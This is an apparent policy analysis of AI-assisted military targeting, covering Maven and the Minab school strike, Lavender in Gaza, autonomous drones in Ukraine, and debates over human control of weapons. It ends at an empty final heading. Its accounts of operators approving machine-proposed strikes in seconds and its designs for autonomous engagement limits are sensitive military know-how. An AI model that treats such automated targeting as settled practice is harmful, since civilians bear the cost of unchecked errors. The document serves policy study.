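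Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said that AI had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds, but that a human always decided what to strike. His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said that AI did the initial screening so that analysts could concentrate on verification, according to an article carried by Jewish World Review. Verification would be the best use of the time saved, but Central Command has given no figures on how long it took or how many proposals analysts rejected.

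The pace of the strikes also does not show how long anyone had to judge each target. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many fixed targets in Iran were probably on lists that the military had built up over decades, and officers could have examined them long before the war.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that preparing a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 and one person two weeks in 2026, according to an opinion column published by Rudaw. If that person worked 80 hours over the two weeks, each target got less than five minutes. Sankar's company sells the software, so he has an incentive to choose a flattering comparison, but critics of Maven could use the same figure as evidence that nobody had time to check the targets.

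#### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media put the death toll at 182. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, and American records still listed it as a military site. The New York Times (2026), citing people briefed on the preliminary investigation, reported that officers at Central Command produced the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

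People dispute whether the software shares the blame. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the base was probably on a list analysts had compiled before the war, and that AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who did not compare them with older images had little reason to notice the change. An internet search would have found the school. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than people.

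Bloomberg later reported that Maven played a larger part. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site as a target, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists that used to take hours had taken minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

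These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People failed to update a record, the software passed the old record on as a recommendation, and other people accepted it. Maven could have contributed to the strike without introducing an error, if its users assumed that a site on its list had been properly checked. But the same outdated record might have led to the same strike in a slower war, so the case does not show that the school would have survived without Maven.

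*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, officials had also repeatedly bypassed alerts to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The alerts came from the Pentagon's own software for developing targets. If CNN's sources are right, people under pressure to produce targets bypassed the checks even when the software alerted them, so better methods for deciding when to alert them would not have solved the problem. The military also missed a note that the site was a school, The Decoder reported, and some targeting experts now want software to compare targets automatically with public maps such as Google's and send any mismatch to a person.

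Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. According to CNN reporting carried by Egypt Independent, an official later said publication was delayed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The Pentagon had not published the findings by late October. Until it does, the strongest evidence about Maven's role comes from anonymous people, some of whom may want to protect the software's reputation or their own.

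#### Faster targeting and its results

A single disaster cannot show whether AI-assisted targeting harms more or fewer civilians overall. That depends on both the share of strikes that go wrong and the number of strikes. If software halved the error rate but allowed ten times as many strikes, the number of wrong strikes would rise fivefold.

There is little evidence from earlier uses. In February 2024, the US military publicly acknowledged for the first time that Maven's algorithms had helped to find the targets of particular strikes, carried out in Iraq that month. According to Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, up to three civilians were reported killed, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars of early experiments with military AI in Somalia, reports that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced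 and finds no evidence that the technology reduced it. The increase could also have other causes, such as a change in the rules for strikes or in the intensity of the fighting.

The speed has also not produced a decisive victory over Iran, which was still attacking American forces in the region in late November. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. The software was built to generate as many valuable targets as possible, not to assess whether striking them would win the war.

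### Lavender in Gaza

Maven mostly recommends places and equipment, while Israel's Lavender software reportedly recommended people. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in +972 Magazine, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said that it scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

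Lavender took over the job of deciding whether a particular man was a fighter, which previously required an officer to study the intelligence on him. According to Abraham's sources, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

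The army had reportedly checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. If this rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people marked were not militants. The officers' 20-second check would have caught very few of these errors. It could catch a woman marked by mistake, since the armed groups had no women in these roles, but a male civilian would pass.

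The army denied this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it was permitted to attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently under the law of war and the army's own rules.

Part of the disagreement is about wording, because a database that ranks people by their likely membership could fit both descriptions. The more important disagreement is about what analysts did with the names. The army could require an independent examination and analysts could still spend only 20 seconds on it. Six officers describing the same routine are more persuasive than one, but they were anonymous and may not have seen how other units worked, and the army has not released records that would confirm or refute their accounts. The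 10 percent figure is the list's error rate, not the share of people killed who were civilians, because not everyone on the list was attacked and many strikes killed people who were not on it.

### Drones that finish the attack in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the best-established reduction in human work is limited to flying the drone's final approach. Once the pilot has locked on to a target, the drone can steer itself the rest of the way, even if it loses its link to the pilot. The pilot still finds the target, chooses it and decides to attack, with as much time as the flight and the battery allow.

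In a 2025 study for CSIS of Ukraine's use of AI in the war, Kateryna Bondar put the success rate at 10 to 20 percent for drones under manual control and 70 to 80 percent for those with autonomous navigation. By those figures, a crew needs an average of five to ten drones per hit under manual control, but fewer than one and a half with autonomous navigation. This would save labour even if every flight still needed a full crew, because the crew would make far fewer flights for each hit.

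These figures are wartime estimates and do not come from a trial in which crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. Units may give drones with the software to their better pilots, which would exaggerate its benefit, or use them where jamming is worst, which would understate it. The figures also define success as hitting the target, so they do not show how often the software switched from tracking a tank to tracking a car beside it, or how often a pilot would have called off the attack in the last few seconds if the link had held.

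#### Russia's V2U

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an analysis of Russia's V2U drone that described its main feature as the ability to search for and select targets by itself. If Russian crews use it that way, software replaces people in finding the target, choosing it and deciding to fire, leaving no time for a human decision after launch.

Experts disagree on whether this amounts to full autonomy, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* takes both positions. It says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later it describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement.

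The statements conflict partly because "full autonomy" has more than one meaning. For Bondar and Mande, end-to-end autonomy means that a drone receives a goal and works out the rest, including what route to take and how to navigate without satellites, identify the target and attack it. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon is broader, and the Harpy drone met it long before this war. The V2U could therefore meet the Pentagon's definition without being autonomous in Bondar and Mande's sense.

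Engineers can learn what a V2U is able to do by examining the computer and software in captured drones, but they cannot tell whether its crew had assigned it a particular vehicle before launch. There is also no public record of how many V2Us have attacked targets they selected themselves, or how many selected the wrong target. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, which has good access to the wreckage and an interest in drawing attention to the threat.

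#### Software above the drones

Both armies have also cut the work of coordinating drones. Ukraine's Delta software began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through chatbots, keeps drones out of one another's way, and helps tell friend from foe. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod, and its drone units already use a system called Glaz/Groza.

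CSIS credits Delta's success to its origins with front-line units, which added functions as they needed them and could reject whatever did not help. There are no public figures on how many staff Delta has replaced or how it has affected the choice of targets, so it cannot yet be compared with Maven.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Work the software took over | Time left for a human decision | Reported failure |
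|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Classifying targets and, in automatic mode, firing | About a minute for the Tornado | Two friendly aircraft shot down, three dead |
| Maven in Iran | Gathering data, proposing targets, matching weapons | Unknown | Contributed to the attack on a school, according to some sources |
| Lavender | Identifying people as militants | About 20 seconds, which the army disputes | About 10 percent of those marked were not militants |
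| Drones with last-stretch guidance | Steering after the pilot has locked on | Until the pilot locks on | No reliable figures |
| V2U | Finding and choosing targets, if reports are right | None after launch | No reliable figures |

The worst reported harm to civilians involves Maven and Lavender, where people formally approved the targets. A rule aimed at weapons that fire by themselves would therefore not have covered the cases in which the most lives were at stake. This does not mean that approval is more dangerous than automatic firing, because the United States and Israel used these systems in huge bombing campaigns, while Patriot fired at a handful of objects in the sky.

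Under Directive 3000.09, Patriot's automatic mode would count as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and the V2U would probably count as an autonomous one if it belonged to the United States. Maven and Lavender would not count as autonomous weapons under either the directive or the description agreed in Geneva, because a person approves each target. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, but it sets no minimum time for this.

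Extra time would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. The Patriot crew needed only to wait, because the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have corrected the computer's mistake. An officer reviewing the school in Minab could have studied the latest satellite image for ten minutes and still seen a building on a military base. The officer needed to compare it with an older image or search Iranian business listings. The officers checking Lavender's names would have had to review the intelligence behind each score, which takes far longer than 20 seconds and which they reportedly did not have to do when using the software.

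## Can one human decision cover many attacks?

Under advance approval, a person decides before launch what a weapon may attack, where and for how long, and the weapon then attacks within those limits without further approval. This can leave the operator with no work to do during the attack. It also makes use of the weeks or years available to the people who design, test and plan the use of a weapon, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to judge what was on the screen.

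Most participants in the debate accept that one decision can sometimes cover several strikes, at least against incoming missiles. They disagree about how much a commander must foresee about each strike, and whether foresight is ever enough when a strike will kill people.

### The case for deciding in advance

The United States made this case in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*. It argued that the key issue is whether a weapon carries out the intentions of its commander and operator, who can set when, where and how it uses force without steering it throughout. For instance, the sensors in SMArt 155 artillery shells look for categories of target that people have programmed in. The gunner does not choose which object the shell hits, but the United States denies that the gunner has handed a decision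 to the shell, because the programming serves the gunner's purpose.

The paper describes two kinds of limit that let a commander approve attacks without knowing the specific targets. One is a boundary, such as the edge of an enemy headquarters complex. The whole complex is a lawful target, so using a weapon that can only operate inside it is like shelling it. The other is a signature, such as a radio frequency that enemy radars emit and civilian objects generally do not. With either limit, the commander may attack almost anything the weapon could hit. A drone that searches farmland for the shape of an army truck is a harder case, because the farmland is not a target and civilian trucks can have the same shape.

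The United States also distinguished judgement from control. An operator may control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise "little, if any, judgment" if approving its proposals has become a reflex. Automation can improve judgement by taking over basic tasks and giving the operator more time to understand the situation. The distinction is a good reason not to treat a click as proof of judgement, including in the 20-second approvals reported in Gaza. It does not show that people judge better before launch, since a tired commander can also sign a plan by reflex.

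The legal scholar Tim McFarland takes the argument further in *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), an essay for the Red Cross's law blog. Weapon software follows decision processes that people defined, so in his view the people who wrote it exercise control in advance. But programmers do not know where or when a commander will use the weapon. McFarland notes in *Minimum levels of human intervention* that autonomous control displaces some people from roles that the law of war assumes they will play.

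The best evidence that control is already spread among several people comes from Merel Ekelhof, a researcher who drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. Her essay on the same blog, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), follows the pilot of an F-16 fighter sent to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs. Before take-off, intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander examine the compound, approve it as a target and estimate the danger to civilians. The pilot does not gather intelligence or analyse the law, but receives a description, coordinates and a recommended weapon. On a cloudy night with heavy rain, the pilot flies within range, the computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses a switch without ever seeing the compound.

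Ekelhof argues that many people share control, acting at different stages, so the question should be whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions. She concludes that asking whether the pilot has meaningful control may be the wrong question. If she is right, automating the pilot's switch would remove very little judgement.

Her example gives less support to approving a whole area, because the many people who shared the work were all judging one particular compound. When a commander approves an area and a type of vehicle, nobody judges the particular vehicle. Distributed control can also fail everywhere at once if everyone relies on the same outdated record, as several people apparently did before the strike on the school in Minab.

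### The case for judging each attack

The campaign group Article 36 told delegates in Geneva that people must apply the law's basic rules attack by attack, taking account of the circumstances of each. In those remarks, Article 36 (2015) accepted that one attack can include several uses of force, but only if it is bounded in time and space. Otherwise an army could stretch the word "attack" until one decision covered a whole campaign. The group listed four things that reduce a user's control over a weapon that finds its own targets:

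- The weapon operates for longer.
- It covers a wider area.
- It relies on broader indicators, meaning the sensor readings that stand in for a target.
- More people and objects nearby match those indicators.

In *Target profiles* (2020), the group contrasts a commander who specifies where and when force will occur with one who specifies only what the weapon should apply force to. Advance approval of an area moves a commander towards the second position. But the group does not insist on a separate approval for every object. Its later treaty proposals would require users to understand the weapon, evaluate the context and limit the duration and area of its use, and would ban weapons that target people (Article 36 (2024)).

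In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed a treaty that would prohibit taking human lives without an informed and considered human decision about those lives "in each and every use of force". He argues that the law of war requires combatants to deliberate about the loss of life and property their actions may cause, rather than prescribing a calculation that a machine could perform. A weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers would still not satisfy him, because nobody would have deliberated.

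Asaro thinks a human decision is adequate only if the person has time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and is accountable. Someone who has to approve a rapid stream of targets "may be no better than an automaton". Asaro and the United States agree that reflexive approval is nearly worthless, but the United States sees this as a reason not to insist on manual control, while Asaro sees it as a reason to give the person more time.

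The Red Cross (ICRC) makes the fullest legal argument, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It counts each time a weapon selects and strikes a target as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. So if drones strike 30 separate vehicles, the person who launched them began 30 attacks. Before launching them, that person had to assess every strike the drones could make, across the whole area and period, allowing for foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only with strict limits on the targets, area, duration and number of strikes.

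So the ICRC, unlike Asaro, can accept one assessment for many strikes on military objects, but it holds that the commander still has work to do after that assessment. Attackers must do everything feasible to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the expected harm excessive, so neither instructions issued in advance nor a timer that switches the weapon off is a sufficient precaution on its own. If an army could feasibly use another weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, the law may require it to do so.

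All these critics rely on the fact that circumstances change between approval and strike. The United States accepts the general point. In its 2018 paper, it says an attack on an authorised target could be "unintended" if, for example, the two sides have agreed a cease-fire since the authorisation. The remaining dispute is over how much change a commander can allow for in advance.

### What counts as one attack

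The United States holds that critics count attacks wrongly. In *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), it argued that the law's duties apply to attacks, not to each firing of a weapon. One firing may be only part of an attack, and switching a weapon on may not be an attack at all. Different people in the chain of command can fulfil different duties. A commander may lawfully lay anti-tank mines in a mountain pass without knowing which tank will come, or switch on a system that shoots down incoming rockets.

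The commander still has to make an assessment before activating such a weapon. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) says this assessment should cover which civilians will be in the area at the time, how well the weapon picks out military targets, how many such targets are likely to be there, what danger each strike poses to civilians, and how well any precautions work. The United States adds that a weapon able to recognise enemy forces entering an area could be more discriminating than a minefield or an artillery barrage. Using it might then itself count as a precaution.

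Mines are an awkward precedent for this argument. The ICRC recounts that governments restricted landmines in 1980 and again in 1996. Most then decided that restrictions had not protected civilians well enough, and agreed in 1997 to ban mines that a person sets off, but not anti-vehicle mines. This history supports the United States somewhat on tanks and the ICRC more strongly on people.

Under the treaty on cluster munitions, a weapon that releases explosive submunitions can escape the ban only if it carries fewer than ten of them and each is designed to detect and engage a single object. The ICRC cites this limit as a possible baseline for rules on autonomous weapons. The treaty shows that governments can agree on how many targets one shot may engage, although the major military powers have not joined it.

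Counting 30 strikes as one attack rather than 30 affects how much harm to civilians is lawful, because the expected harm from an attack must not be excessive compared with its military advantage. If the strikes form one attack, a commander can justify the harm from one strike by what that strike contributes to the whole attack. The ICRC allows this when the strikes are related, as when drones destroy the radars of a single air-defence system, but not when a weapon strikes unrelated targets that it happens to encounter. Each of those strikes needs its own justification.

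Covering many strikes with one decision does not itself add errors. Suppose a commander is 99 percent sure that each of 30 strikes will be lawful. If the risks are independent, the chance that all 30 will be lawful is only 74 percent, but 30 separate approvals, each with the same confidence, would give the same result.

A planner's mistakes, unlike an operator's, tend to affect many strikes at once. If the planner wrongly assumes that civilians have left a valley, that error affects every strike there. An operator who looks at each vehicle shortly before the strike may notice the first family car and call off the remaining strikes. This advantage disappears if the operator has no time to look, or sees only what the planner's data already contained.

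A single rule for every weapon may therefore be a mistake. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that milder control may be enough for some defences against rockets and missiles, or for weapons in very limited environments. They find it deeply problematic to leave a weapon unrestrained after launch where civilians are present. This middle position fits the examples on both sides better than a general permission or Asaro's demand for a human decision every time, but somebody still has to decide which environments are limited enough.

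### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define what makes control meaningful, wherever in the process people exercise it. They start from a theory of free will, which holds that people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. They extend this theory to machines and arrive at two conditions that a system must meet.

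The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. To test this, we ask how the system would respond if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It succeeded only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon could fail in the same way if most of the army trucks in its training pictures were on dirt tracks. It might score well in tests and then attack a farmer's truck on a dirt track.

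Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The condition fails if, for example, programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use the army's responsibility, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

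Advance approval can meet both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that control always requires a human decision close to the time of each attack. They also reject the claim, which they attribute to the scholar Roorda, that following NATO's existing targeting procedures is enough. A commander would have to know, among other things, how well the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and whether staff could switch it off at once. Ordering a commander to consider these questions does not ensure that the commander can answer them.

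People can also meet the tracking condition by simplifying a system's surroundings. A self-driving car that handles pedestrians badly may still be under control in a lane that pedestrians cannot enter. Likewise, a weapon that cannot recognise surrender undermines control less if it attacks only uncrewed boats. This is a philosophical reason for the limits the Red Cross wants on targets and places.

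The theory's inventors acknowledge a gap in it. The theory requires a system to respond "sufficiently" to the relevant reasons, but people can disagree about which reasons are relevant and how much response is sufficient. A person can also have control and still act wrongly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls it, and is guilty for that reason.

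#### A machine that chooses when to ask

The two conditions can be used to judge machines that request help only when they need it. Such a machine meets the tracking condition if it requests help whenever a person would have good reason to want a say. Software that requests help when it can't confidently identify an object responds to one such reason. But in the earlier example of a tank beside a hospital, it would identify the tank and not request help, so it would fail to track the danger to the patients.

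Software that learns from a penalty for each request also responds to a human reason, the wish to save the operator's time, but that is the wrong reason not to report a possible civilian.

The tracing condition requires someone to know which cases the machine will not flag for human review. The operator usually does not know, and may take the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well. The engineer who set the threshold may know how often the machine failed to flag its errors in tests, but may regard firing as the commander's responsibility. This is the division of understanding that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn about. A commander could close the gap by studying those test results and taking responsibility for accepting the rate of unflagged errors. But the results go out of date if the machine keeps adjusting its threshold in use.

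Cars that pass control between driver and software raise a similar problem. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use these cars as an example in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* to turn the tracking condition into more specific design requirements.

### Who gets the blame

Tracing concerns who ought to answer for a machine, but in practice the blame may fall on someone else. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents with automated systems and the media coverage of them. She found that people may hold a human responsible who had limited control over the system's actions. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary of her argument by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology at the expense of the nearest operator,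 who takes the blame.

A possible example is the Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for the loss of the F-18. The 2018 American paper cites studies of Patriot accidents as evidence that failures often result from operator error, which better training could prevent. But Hawley blamed the Army, which had trained the crews. Even when "operator error" fairly describes the last step in such an accident, it is a poor guide to who could have prevented it.

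Requiring a click for each target can make this problem worse. If an operator has 20 seconds, relies on the software's label and approves a strike on a civilian car, the record will show a human decision. According to MIT Technology Review, Elish wants regulators to ask whether the role they give an operator is reasonable. Asaro calls it irresponsible to design systems that force people to decide under such conditions.

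Advance approval moves blame up the chain of command, which is fairer if the commander chose the limits and understood the weapon. But it can divide responsibility among so many people that nobody answers for a death. Under the principles the United States proposed in 2020, designers, purchasing officials, commanders and operators are each responsible for their own decisions, which must be judged by the information available at the time. Accidental harm to civilians does not in itself violate the law of war. Each person may have acted reasonably on what they knew, even though someone with all the information would have stopped the attack.

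The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* uses the case of a strike that kills six noncombatants to argue that the public is wrong to ask only about the operator. Investigators should also look at the developers and at the planner who authorised the weapon for that region. This would reduce the unfairness that Elish describes, as long as it doesn't excuse an operator who had time to see a clear warning and ignored it.

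### Thirty possible targets in ten minutes

An invented example shows how these positions differ in practice. Drones over farmland report 30 possible enemy armoured vehicles, with crews inside, within ten minutes. The army could arrange the human decisions in four ways.

| Arrangement | Operators | Time per target | What people examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approval for each target | 1 | 20 seconds | Each target |
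| One approval for each group of ten | 1 | 20 seconds | Each target, if the operator looks at all ten |
| Two minutes for each target | 6 | 2 minutes | Each target |
| Approval of the area before launch | None during the attack | None | The area, the type of target and the plan |

These times apply only if operators never pause. Performance tends to drop when operators are busy 70 percent of the time or more. If they stay below that threshold, a single operator has 14 seconds per target, and giving each target two minutes takes nine operators.

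Approving vehicles in groups reduces the number of clicks but doesn't give the operator more time to consider each vehicle. An operator who reviews three groups of ten in ten minutes has 200 seconds for each group, which is still 20 seconds per vehicle. Seeing ten together may help the operator notice that one is a tractor, but group approval also lets the operator approve all ten after looking properly at only two. If the vehicles appear at regular intervals, the tenth in each group appears three minutes after the first, which may have driven into a village by then.

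Six operators have time to compare a vehicle with a map or an older image, but the extra 100 seconds help little if they have only the same blurred picture. Each operator also sees only five of the vehicles, so someone else has to consider the combined effect of 30 strikes on the area.

A commander who approves the area beforehand might spend two hours on the decision with a lawyer and an intelligence officer. That averages four minutes for each of the 30 vehicles, more than in any other arrangement. But they spend none of that time on a particular vehicle, because they do not yet know which vehicles the drones will find.

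The standards would judge the arrangements roughly as follows:

| Standard | 20 seconds each | Groups of ten | Two minutes each | Area approved before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed if the design permits appropriate judgement | The same | The same | Allowed, normally after two senior reviews |
| Geneva draft of December 2025 | No minimum time | No minimum time | No minimum time | Allowed within limits on targets, area, time and number of engagements |
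| ICRC | Lawful only if the operator does everything feasible to verify targets | The same, but harder to show | Easiest to defend | Only where civilians are absent, with supervision and a way to intervene |
| Article 36 | Doubtful if the operator approves without real awareness | More doubtful | Probably acceptable | Only if the area and period are small enough to assess |
| Asaro | Doubtful, for lack of time to deliberate | Unacceptable if one decision stands for ten | Acceptable if the operators are trained and informed | Unacceptable |
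| Tracking and tracing | Depends on what the operator can notice in 20 seconds | The same | More likely to pass | Can pass if the drones respond to the relevant facts and the commander understands their limits |

Under the American and Geneva texts, it makes little difference whether operators check targets for 20 seconds or two minutes, although the longer time takes six times as many people. Testers could decide that 20 seconds is not enough for appropriate judgement in farmland, but neither text requires them to. The requirement to do everything feasible may put more pressure on an army. An army with five idle trained operators would struggle to argue that it could not have checked the targets for longer. An army that had never trained them could argue this more easily, so the requirement gives armies a perverse reason to keep their crews small.

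Whether the area should be approved depends mostly on whether there are civilians on the farmland. If all the civilians have left, the ICRC's main objection no longer applies, provided that someone supervises the drones and can stop them. Asaro's objection still applies, because there are people in the vehicles. At harvest time, when tractors use the same tracks as the tanks, the ICRC would rule out the plan. The United States would leave the commander to decide whether the expected loss of civilian life was excessive.

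## How can operators' work be reduced without weakening control over force?

An army can cut much of the work of supervising weapons by automating movement, letting weapons act alone only within narrow limits, and giving people enough time to judge targets. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from laboratories, airports and work with robots, not from units that use weapons, so an army that adopts them would need to check that its own operators still catch the machine's mistakes. The most direct way is to plant mistakes and count how many the operators stop.

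### Automating movement and reserving the choice of target

Software can take over flying, navigation and collision avoidance while a person still chooses the target and decides to fire. The best support for this is the Tomahawk simulation, in which operators with fully automatic navigation handled up to 12 missiles and still approved mission decisions. Ukrainian drones that steer themselves after the pilot locks on to a target divide the work in a similar way.

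Automating the steering can reduce an operator's work only so far. In the earlier example, each drone needed six minutes of steering and four minutes of target checks an hour. A perfect autopilot removes 60 percent of that work, so an operator who checks targets as carefully as before can supervise two and a half times as many drones. Supervising more than that would mean spending less time on each drone's checks. An army can protect the checks by first deciding how long they should take and then calculating how many drones an operator can supervise. An operator who is busy 70 percent of the time has 42 minutes an hour for checks, which is enough for ten drones at four minutes each or five at eight.

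This division of labour can still fail. Software that finds and labels vehicles influences the operator's choice, even if the operator always makes that choice. Endsley and Kaber found that people recover less well from a breakdown in automation when they have not been carrying out the actions themselves. The operator also needs a working radio link when making the choice.

### Asking more often when a mistake would do more harm

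Designers can set a weapon to ask for approval whenever the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the burden of asking. Suppose a check takes 30 seconds. If officials think avoiding a wasted shot at a decoy is worth an hour of an operator's time, the weapon should ask when the chance of error is above 1 in 120. If they think avoiding an attack on a bus full of civilians is worth 10,000 hours, the weapon should ask when the chance is above 1 in 1.2 million.

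Testers would need millions of cases to show that software estimates such a small chance correctly. When a mistake could cause severe harm, the rule therefore in effect requires the software to ask for approval every time. Officials could say so and list the attacks that always need approval, such as any near a hospital. Operators would then save work mainly on decoys, uncrewed boats and other targets where a mistake would kill nobody.

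The evidence for setting thresholds this way comes from work on robots and from data on matters such as loans and diagnoses. There would be more requests in a town than at sea, so an army would need more operators there. The method also fails if the software has the wrong information about what is at risk. American records still listed the school in Minab as a military site, so a weapon relying on them would have applied the threshold for military sites.

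### Limits that force a fresh decision

Limits on area, duration, target type and number of engagements let a weapon act alone until it reaches one of them. These limits preserve more control if reaching one ends the weapon's permission to attack, rather than producing an alert that an operator can dismiss. A person then has to decide again whether to continue the attacks.

In the earlier case of a planner who wrongly assumes that civilians have left a valley, a limit on engagements would reduce the harm. If permission for 30 strikes lapses after five, the mistake can affect only five strikes before someone looks at what the drones hit. Completing all 30 would then take five more decisions, and probably another drone to film the results, because a drone that explodes on impact cannot show what it destroyed. Renewing the permission becomes a formality if nobody has new information, and an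 army can also set limits so wide that its weapons never reach them.

Engineers can enforce limits with runtime assurance. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends it mainly as a way to test autonomous machines safely. A simple, predictable program monitors the more complicated one and puts the machine into a safe state if the machine leaves set bounds, so the target-selecting software does not have to enforce its own limits. The drawbacks include added complexity, extra computing and the need to test the safeguard itself.

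The guidebook also warns that defining the safety boundary is difficult. A program can easily check a clock, and can check a position on a map if it has a reliable fix. But it cannot check that no civilians are nearby unless it can recognise them, and the weapon's main software may fail at that same task.

### Caps on decisions per hour

An army could limit the number of target decisions each operator makes. It would start from the time a proper check takes and keep 30 percent of the hour free:

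cap = 0.7 × 3,600 seconds ÷ seconds per check

This gives 126 decisions an hour at 20 seconds each, 84 at 30 seconds and 21 at two minutes. The formula does not show how long a proper check takes, so testers would have to measure that. Support for the cap is indirect, because the cap rests on the 70 percent rule of thumb.

An hourly cap also fails when targets arrive in bursts. Thirty vehicles in ten minutes would not break a cap of 84 an hour, although the operator would have only 20 seconds for each. A cap of seven decisions in any five minutes allows the same hourly total but no more than 14 vehicles in ten minutes. The army would have to count each vehicle separately, or an operator could approve ten as one group with a single click. The software must also hold or drop any proposals above the cap. If it treated the operator's silence as consent, the cap would increase the number of attacks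 that nobody had examined.

### Minimum times and stated reasons

Locking the approval button for 30 seconds would prevent two-second approvals, but it might not make people look harder. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker and colleagues review earlier attempts to stop people missing rare targets. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate the problem. Showing them which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at did not help, and having two people search had mixed results.

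Changing the question worked better. When experimenters asked people to pick the object that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present, rare targets were no longer harder to find than common ones. But people missed rare targets again when other researchers then asked them to decide whether the object they had picked was a target. A weapons crew could try asking operators to pick the most doubtful of ten proposals. The operators would still have to decide whether to reject it, and the laboratory results suggest that they might make mistakes in that decision.

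*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways to keep people from automatically approving a machine's recommendations. People should judge a case before they see the recommendation, and give a reason whether they agree or disagree with it, because approval becomes the easier choice if only a rejection needs a reason. The book also recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which people agreed with the machine, and making sure that overruling it does not harm anyone's career.

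If writing a reason adds 20 seconds to a 30-second check, the cap drops from 84 decisions an hour to 50. Operators may also paste the same sentence every time. A specific question, such as what is within 100 metres of the target, is harder to answer without looking.

### When the link fails

For most attacks on the ground, a sensible rule would let a weapon that loses contact finish attacking a target a person has already chosen, but not select a new one. If it had no approved target, it would return, land or disable itself. Approvals should also expire, because a truck that was in an open field ten minutes ago may now be beside a school.

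Engineers can build a weapon either to continue or to stop when it has no input from its operator. DARPA's CODE drones continued their mission after losing contact, while the simulated robot that Gaus and colleagues tested had fewer collisions if it waited after asking for help. The Department of Defense guidebook advises testers to simulate network failures and check that the machine fails in a controlled way. Tests of a weapon should include losing the link after the weapon has requested approval but before the answer arrives.

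The main drawback of stopping is that an enemy can prevent attacks by jamming. When the rule lets an attack continue, the operator can no longer call it off if a civilian approaches. The safe response also depends on the weapon. A drone that drops out of the sky may kill someone below, and a ship's gun that stops firing when it loses contact with a distant supervisor leaves the crew unprotected.

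### Planting errors to test the person and machine together

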